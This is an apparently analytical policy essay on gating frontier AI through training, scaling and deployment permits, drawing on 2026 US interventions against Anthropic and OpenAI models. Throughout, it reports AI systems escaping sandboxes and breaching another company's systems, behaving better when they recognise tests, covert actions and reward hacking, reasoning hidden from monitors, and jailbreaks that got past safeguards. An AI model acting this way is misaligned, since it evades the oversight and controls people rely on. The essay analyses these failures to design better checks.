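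| FRONTIER Act | Registration | None | Published report | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | The company goes ahead, and existing orders lapse |
| Anthropic's draft | None | None | None | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The company goes ahead |

### Objections from opponents

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called the ban in the Sanders–Casar bill "a profound mistake" as soon as the bill's sponsors announced it (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that better AI would speed up medical research and lower costs for families. He said that these benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks remain speculative, and that safety work should continue alongside development.

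Roll Call reported that Casar answered the objection about medicine by saying the bill would not pause all AI. Many medical systems do use far less than 10^25 operations. But general-purpose models are increasingly useful in research, and a pause on new ones would delay some discoveries. ITIF has a point here, and the sponsors would do better to acknowledge the delay and argue that it is justified. ITIF's description of the risks is less convincing after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but people had been dismissing that kind of failure as speculative.

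Employees of several leading AI companies also endorsed the bill, which suggests that outsiders aren't the only ones who worry. A few signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think, however. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

ITIF's other main objection is that a pause in the United States won't make China stop. Sanders answers that the two countries should negotiate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did over nuclear weapons. The bill would tell the government to seek an international ban, but the American pause would not have to wait for one. If negotiations failed, the United States would have given up its lead, and the only benefit would be fewer dangerous American models. Whether that is worthwhile depends on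 how likely a developer is to lose control of its model, and ITIF and Sanders disagree about that.

The objection is much weaker against a permit with a short deadline. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each model spends 45 days under review. The review would use up at most a quarter of the lead, and less if it ran alongside tests the developer would do anyway. Even supporters of regulation can prefer such a scheme to a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

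The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, objected that the testing and possible licensing in Blackburn's bill would be manageable for established developers but harder on startups, and that American products would fall behind those of countries without such rules. A high threshold addresses much of the concern about startups, because a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations isn't small. The FRONTIER Act also limits many of its duties to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. The criticism applies more to ControlAI's rules, which have a much lower hardware threshold. Even a high threshold could protect the leading companies from a well-funded newcomer, which would have to learn the permit process while mastering the technology.

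### A worked example with three permits

The scheme below combines parts of these proposals with rules from oil and mining, and nobody has proposed it in this form. The developer Larkfield and all its figures are imaginary. A single authority with no duty to promote AI issues the permits.

The authority has 30 days to decide on a training permit, 15 on a scaling permit and 45 on a deployment permit. Missing a deadline doesn't count as approval. Larkfield can ask a court to order a decision, but it can't go ahead without one. Each permit states that it gives no right to the next.

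| | Training permit | Scaling permit | Deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned run of more than 10^26 operations | Going above the computation or test score allowed by the current permit | Giving anyone outside the company access to the model |
| Evidence file | Training plan, forecast of capabilities, risk assessment and a security inspection | Test results so far, an explanation of any gap from the forecast, and a new forecast | Safety case, full test results, an outside evaluator's report and a plan for monitoring use |
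| Conditions | Tests at fixed checkpoints, secure storage and limits on use by staff | New limits, stronger security and no unsupervised use by staff | A stated form of access, working safeguards and prompt incident reports |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or after six if training hasn't begun | After six months, or when the model reaches the new limits | After 12 months, or on any major change to the model |
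| Grounds for refusal | Weak security, no credible forecast, or expected harm above a published limit | An unexplained jump in capability, or safeguards too weak for the new level | Failure to meet any published requirement, or a serious danger that the requirements did not foresee |

The forecast and the list of requirements come from Salvador, and the limit on jumps in capability comes from Anderljung and colleagues. The six-month deadline for starting, which resembles Norway's drill-or-drop rule, stops Larkfield from using a permit years after receiving it, when the evidence behind it is out of date.

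Larkfield has 200,000 chips. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, so together they perform 8 × 10^19 a second. The company wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which will take about 29 days. It forecasts that the finished model will complete 15% of a secret set of computer break-in tasks. The authority grants a training permit with two limits: 2 × 10^26 operations and a score of 20%. (How far anyone could trust such a score is a separate problem.)

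At the halfway checkpoint the model scores 9%, roughly as forecast. Larkfield then tries a new post-training method, and the score rises to 24%. Training has used only 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so a permit based on computation alone would let the company continue. Because the score has passed its limit, Larkfield has to stop training and apply for a scaling permit. At $2 per chip-hour, Larkfield has spent about $250 million.

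Larkfield asks for new limits of 2.5 × 10^26 operations and 40%. The extra training would take ten days and cost about $97 million. Leaving the chips idle during a 15-day review would cost $144 million, more than the training itself, so Larkfield would use them for other work. Next time it would probably apply as soon as an early checkpoint showed signs of trouble. The authority will also know about the idle chips, and has to avoid rushing its review because of them.

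Larkfield shows that smaller experiments with the new method produced similar gains, which explains the jump. The authority grants the scaling permit on condition that the company strengthens its protection against theft and doesn't let the model work unsupervised. If the authority had refused, the model would still have had its existing capabilities, so Larkfield would have had to lock that version away and go back to a copy saved before the score passed 20%. A developer that keeps copies can undo some of its training, unlike an oil company that has drilled a well.

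The finished model scores 33%, and Larkfield applies to deploy it through its own website and to publish its weights. The authority approves the website deployment for 12 months because the company can monitor users there and switch the model off. It refuses to allow publication because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards, and nobody could recall the weights.

Five months later, Larkfield wants to add software that lets the model work for days without supervision. This is a major change, so the deployment permit no longer covers the product and the company has to apply again. If the new software also pushes the model's score above 40%, Larkfield will need another scaling permit first.

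## What could each AI gate test, and how far could the tests be trusted?

An AI authority could judge a developer's security with some confidence, but it would have much weaker evidence about what a model can do and how it will behave. In the worked example, Larkfield's first two permits depended heavily on forecasts of a single test score. Such forecasts can be badly wrong, and a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested.

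### Before training

The authority has no model to examine yet, so it has to rely on the developer's plan and security, the record of its earlier models, and its forecast for the new one.

Security is the easiest of these to check. Inspectors can try to break into the developer's network, count the people who can copy the weights, and confirm that the test machines have no route to the internet. If something fails, the developer can usually fix it before the run begins.

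Forecasts are harder to check. Developers train a series of small models, plot how their errors fall as computation rises, and extend the curve to the large model they plan to build. This works fairly well for forecasting how accurately the large model will predict text, but much less well for forecasting its skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on how test scores change with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

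Even text prediction can suddenly improve faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecaster who extended the old line from February to November would have expected a fall of about 0.017. The new line gives a fall of about 0.117, more than five years of progress at the old rate.

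Progress can also speed up at different times for different developers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread still active in 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's scores on a broad capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. An authority that judged Anthropic's forecasts by Anthropic's own record would have missed the change, even though it had already happened at a competitor.

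A forecast that correctly predicts test results may also mislead about real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths that benchmark trends imply models can complete with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a model rated at 33 hours on benchmarks would reliably complete only one-hour tasks in the company's everyday research. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ratios, because the tasks differ so much, but an applicant should have to state which kind of task its forecast covers.

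In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them.

An authority could still learn from forecasts by scoring them. Suppose a developer has to give a range for its model's result on each of 20 tests, and says it is 90% sure of each range. About two results should fall outside their ranges. If the misses are independent, a developer with well-judged ranges would have six or more only about 1% of the time. An authority that saw that many could demand wider ranges and more frequent checks on the next run.

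### Computation as a trigger for the scaling gate

During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. For the scaling gate, the authority sets a limit in advance, though deciding what to limit is hard. When a checkpoint crosses the limit, the developer has to stop training and apply for a new permit.

Most of the bills before Congress use computation as their measure because it is easy to track. But a model can improve a great deal after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program that must pass a test, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and got 18 months of improvement from post-training alone. Under a limit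 on pretraining computation, all of these would have counted as the same model.

The authority could count the computation used in reinforcement learning towards the total, as the FRONTIER Act does with later fine-tuning. This would close the most obvious loophole, but it wouldn't make the total a good measure of ability, because the same amount of computation can have very different effects in pretraining and in reinforcement learning.

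Users can also improve a model's answers without further training by letting it compute for longer on each one. On a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, a hundred times more computation per answer has typically raised reasoning models' scores from roughly 20% to 80%. The model's weights stay the same, so a count of training operations would not reflect the improvement. An authority that tests a model on a small budget may approve something much weaker than what a wealthy customer can run.

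Developers now need less computation for a frontier model than many rules assume. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. Larkfield's training permit, triggered at 10^26 operations, would have missed these models.

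Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That would help for a while, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run. If algorithms keep improving this quickly, an authority would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would cover more and more harmless models.

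### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each fragment that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the fragments that actually followed. If it gave two fragments probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

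GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news' summary of the essay. OpenAI says a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea and said developers should also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This resembles a scaling permit, but nobody would issue it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman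 didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger because it covers broad ability in a single number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. It may also give warning of skills that nobody has thought to test. Developers can measure it after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, when a refusal would cost them less because they haven't yet spent the post-training budget.

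Companies' scores, such as the 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and the 0.237 that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2, aren't comparable yet, because OpenAI measures loss on private code that Anthropic can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models divide text into fragments differently, which also affects the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. The third party should keep it secret, because a developer facing a limit would benefit from a model that happened to do badly on that text.

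### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

First, loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning. The figures 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models show how much this matters. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

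| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which differ by 22 points at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 is a worse case for the proposal, because a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped it and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Pretraining computation would also have ranked these two models wrongly. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that GPT-4.5 took another tenfold increase in pretraining, whereas o3 used the older GPT-4o as its base.

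These examples are from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving. Mowshowitz points out that its loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Loss is falling quickly again in 2026, so a limit would now slow OpenAI down, but it still wouldn't capture everything that makes a model more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could, for instance, change how they finish pretraining or train partly for something other than predicting the next fragment of text. The product need not suffer, because customers don't buy low loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every Z in the test text. That trick is easy to spot, but auditors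 would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. They might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden.

According to Kaplan, capability scores are harder to manipulate, because a company that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or lie. I think this is true of companies, but the argument doesn't cover a model that does badly on purpose when it recognises a test.

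The third objection is that limiting pretraining alone would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and if one accidentally rewards cheating, intensive training can make the model cheat more. Kaplan also reported automated audits that scored misaligned behaviour in four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2, the strongest, 2.67.

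This is thin evidence that stronger pretraining makes models safer. It comes from four models made by one company. Kaplan also acknowledged that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so some of its better score may reflect good behaviour that occurs only during tests.

OpenAI has the opposite worry. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and monitors can check these for signs of trouble. But with better pretraining, a model can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki said in September that OpenAI could rely on this kind of monitoring less and less, partly for this reason. Kaplan accepts the problem but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

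Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite its flaws, provided a reasonable third party decides who has complied. They also warn that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held. Suppose those discoveries would otherwise have cut loss by 0.013 a month, about the 2026 rate. If the limit lasts six months, the developer's next run could cut loss by as much as 0.078 in one step. The authority should therefore relax the limit gradually, or it will cause the kind of jump the scaling gate is meant to prevent.

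Given these problems, a scaling gate needs more than one trigger. Kaplan suggests keeping loss as an early warning and adding capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The authority could require a new application when a model or developer crosses the limit on any one measure. That would miss fewer dangerous models, but it would also stop more safe ones.

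### Testing a finished model

After training, the authority can test the model itself. Evaluators might check whether it can break into a computer network or help a novice with a biological weapon. A high score shows that the model can do the task, but a low score doesn't rule that out, because evaluators with better tools or a larger budget might get it to succeed.

When a model scores close to the limit, chance can decide whether it passes. Larkfield's model scored 24% at a checkpoint where the limit was 20%. If the secret test has 100 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 32%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin falls below 3 points. But writing 1,000 realistic tasks is expensive, and evaluators need harder ones each time models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are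 improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. Evaluators who watch 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of missing it. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day.

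More testing doesn't solve the problem if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random test and a random piece of real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%. Models have become far more capable since, so an authority should assume that they are now better at this.

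Recognising a test also changes what models do. In September 2025 OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained the model o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and tested it in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that the model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was in a test. They couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement, so an authority that saw only the two percentages would have been too confident in the result.

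Evaluators also have to test the safeguards around a model, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards across a range of harmful topics. The UK's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found one in every system it tested. Finding them was getting harder, though. For biological misuse, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

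Seven hours is a large improvement but still less than a working day. An authority should record how long its testers took and what skills they needed, not just whether the safeguards passed. It should also let testers adapt their attacks to the safeguards being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

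### An AI safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why all these results add up to an acceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- The model isn't able to cause a catastrophe.
- The model might be able to, but controls such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- The model wouldn't cause one even if it could.
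- AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model to be safe.

Inability is the simplest argument to make, but it becomes less believable as models improve, so developers of frontier models will increasingly have to rely on controls. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) works through the example of an agent that a company uses internally and that might try to steal data. A red team (people who play the attacker) makes a model attempt the theft in a realistic copy of the workplace, and the company measures how often its controls stop the attempt.

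The company then has to argue that the red team got the model to perform as well as it can, that the controls work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. The first claim worries me most. If the model can devise a better theft than the red team did, the measured success rate is too optimistic, and the company may have no way to find out before the model tries.

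Pachocki wants developers to build up safety cases for more capable AI, and calls for "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. As with offshore safety cases, the quality would depend on how well reviewers could challenge them, and reviewers would also need to see the evidence. When METR assessed how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, it had unusually good access, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. An authority with full access would avoid the redactions but would still have to interpret the evidence.

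### When the stages overlap

Developers keep training models after release, and small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a deployment permit requires a new review whenever an update raises a dangerous-capability score by 5 points or more. Six updates of 4 points each would raise the score by 24 points without a review. The authority should compare each update with the version it approved, not with the previous update. New tools need similar treatment, because a model with access to a company's email can do damage that it couldn't do in a chat window.

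Harm can also come before any release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) confirms that the July breach at Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's internal security tests. Training itself can be dangerous, because in reinforcement learning the model acts on real computers inside an isolated environment, or sandbox. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from one of its training sandboxes.

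A training permit therefore has to cover containment as well as theft. The authority could also add a gate at the point where a model first gets access to the internet, the company's own code or its research systems. According to 机器之心, Kaplan supports a version of this in which a developer would wait some days before using a new frontier model for AI research. A few days is enough for automated tests but probably not for a careful trial with human volunteers, so the developer might have to start with restricted use and widen it as results came in.

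### How errors combine across the gates

The authority could catch a dangerous model, or stop a safe one by mistake, at any of the three imperfect gates. Nobody has measured the rates at which AI tests miss dangerous models or fail safe ones, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Suppose each of three gates misses 40% of dangerous models. If the gates' errors are independent, 6.4% of dangerous models get through all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If all three gates miss the same models, 40% get through, because the second and third gates catch nothing that the first missed.

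Suppose each of three independent gates wrongly refuses 5% of safe models. A safe model then has an 85.7% chance of passing all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the scheme wrongly stops 14.3% of safe models.

Real gates would probably fall somewhere between independent and identical. For example, 20% of dangerous models might recognise and pass every test, while each gate catches 75% of the rest. Each gate would then still catch 60% of all dangerous models (75% of 80%).

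| Number of gates | Dangerous models missed, independent errors | Dangerous models missed, if 20% fool every gate | Safe models wrongly stopped, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 20.3% | 18.5% |

In the partly shared case, a fourth gate catches only one more of every hundred dangerous models and wrongly stops about four more of every hundred safe ones. At least 20% of dangerous models get through, however many gates the authority adds.

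Most of the models that the authority stops may also be safe. If 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, three independent gates stop about 47 of them, but also about 135 of the 950 safe ones, so roughly three-quarters of refusals are mistakes. Developers would complain, and they would be partly right. A quick second test would correct many of the mistakes, and wrongly stopping a model usually just delays its developer, whereas a dangerous model that passes may do irreversible damage. But each retest also gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, so the authority should use new tasks and limit the number of attempts.

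The authority would gain more from using different kinds of evidence at different gates than from adding gates that rely on the same kind. A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass a behavioural test at every gate, but this ability wouldn't help it pass an inspection of whether its sandbox is cut off from the internet.

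## Which AI approvals already operate, and what have they blocked?

None of the main AI powers (the United States, the European Union and China) requires developers to get permission before training or scaling a frontier model. China does require companies to register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 federal officials suspended two of Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its own. Both interventions ended within three weeks.

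### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and federal officials began planning some kind of review. Some of them publicly compared it to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release, while some industry officials wanted 14. The order President Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

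*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of a model's hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The order also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early.

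The 30 days end when those partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long a developer can then wait before putting it on public sale.

The order prevents anyone from reading its section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory scheme. This is narrower than the description in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which says the order expressly rules out creating any mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models. Another section preserves every power agencies already have under other laws, and the order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

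The administration had little choice but to call the framework voluntary. Just Security points out that the president could lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing only under an existing statute, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new one from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department invoked an existing statute.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations defending computer systems.

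At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The Commerce Department used export law. The "deemed export" rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. According to Lawfare, Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security reports that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

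Lawfare considered this legal basis plausible on its face, but its details did not fit the order well. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The order, however, covered nearly every foreigner, so even a British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco would have lost access. Commerce also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. The essay adds that Anthropic could plausibly have claimed an exemption for widely available software. The department withdrew the order before any court ruled on these questions.

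The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

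Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's filters but no danger unique to Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and officials may have feared that the technique would work on more dangerous requests. Outsiders can't judge, because the government has published no evidence.

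Other agencies did not formally review Commerce's reasoning. Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and counts 18 days from start to finish.

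Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). That standard is too broad for a company to design a model that meets it.

The department also got commitments about future models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security measures. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but an emergency order about one released model ended with a stronger promise of checks before release, which will probably matter more than the new filter.

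### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under the order. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

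OpenAI agreed to a request from the offices, which used no legal power that anyone has identified. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers and officials responded with feedback. About 20 organisations got access at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

OpenAI had shown officials its plans and what the models could do. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. Sol therefore fell below the "critical" level for hacking by OpenAI's own standards. The company had also used more than 700,000 chip-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

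Officials haven't explained why they wanted a delay despite these results, or what later satisfied them. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. The company scheduled the general release for 9 July, so the request delayed it by 13 days. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step and objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

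Neither intervention would have done much about internal use, which led to the July breach at Hugging Face.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but didn't publish it. The order requires secrecy for the tests and for the threshold that decides which models are covered, but not for the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

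What outsiders know of the final version comes mainly from people who attended briefings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they describe these terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.
- The government can review the model for 30 days before release. During that time, the developer keeps it in a high-security environment, limits employees' access and logs who uses it.
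- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- Open models are exempt.

Companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), while smaller developers complained about being shut out. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) examined it in *The Many Open Questions*.

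The framework exempts open models, although a check before release is most useful for them. If officials find a problem after release, a developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but can't recall an open one. The exemption may be tolerable while the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, but the framework offers no protection if an open model catches up.

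Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to their public versions. This gives testers the most realistic product, but it means the review happens when refusal is hardest to justify.

The limits on employees' access are more promising because they make the review period a partial check on internal use. But if a developer uses a model in-house for months before approaching the government, the limits don't apply during that time.

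### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the government already licenses AI models in practice. It argues that several steps combine to create a licensing regime, though none does so alone. The government decides which models it will review and by what standard, helps to choose early users, and has shown that it can remove a product from the market. OpenAI agreed to its delay two weeks after seeing an Anthropic product removed in this way. The Center also worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

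Critics on the right hold much the same view. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the June order had really established involuntary preapproval. He has since joined OpenAI. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the order "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

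The government describes the framework as a voluntary partnership that gives defenders early access to powerful models. OpenAI also called its delay voluntary. This is legally accurate, because OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any known rule.

A request can still be hard to refuse. Suppose officials ask a company to wait 13 days, and the company thinks refusing might bring an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's. If it counts only lost days, it should agree when the chance of a shutdown is above 13/18, or 72%. If a shutdown would also drive away customers worth another 30 days of sales, the threshold falls to 13/48, or 27%. In late June, with Fable still offline, a company could easily have put the chance that high.

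I think the critics are right that the most capable closed models now face a release gate in practice. But "licensing" makes it sound too orderly, because companies don't know what they have to prove, who will decide or how to appeal, as they would under an ordinary permit scheme. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that developers can lose a flagship product with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

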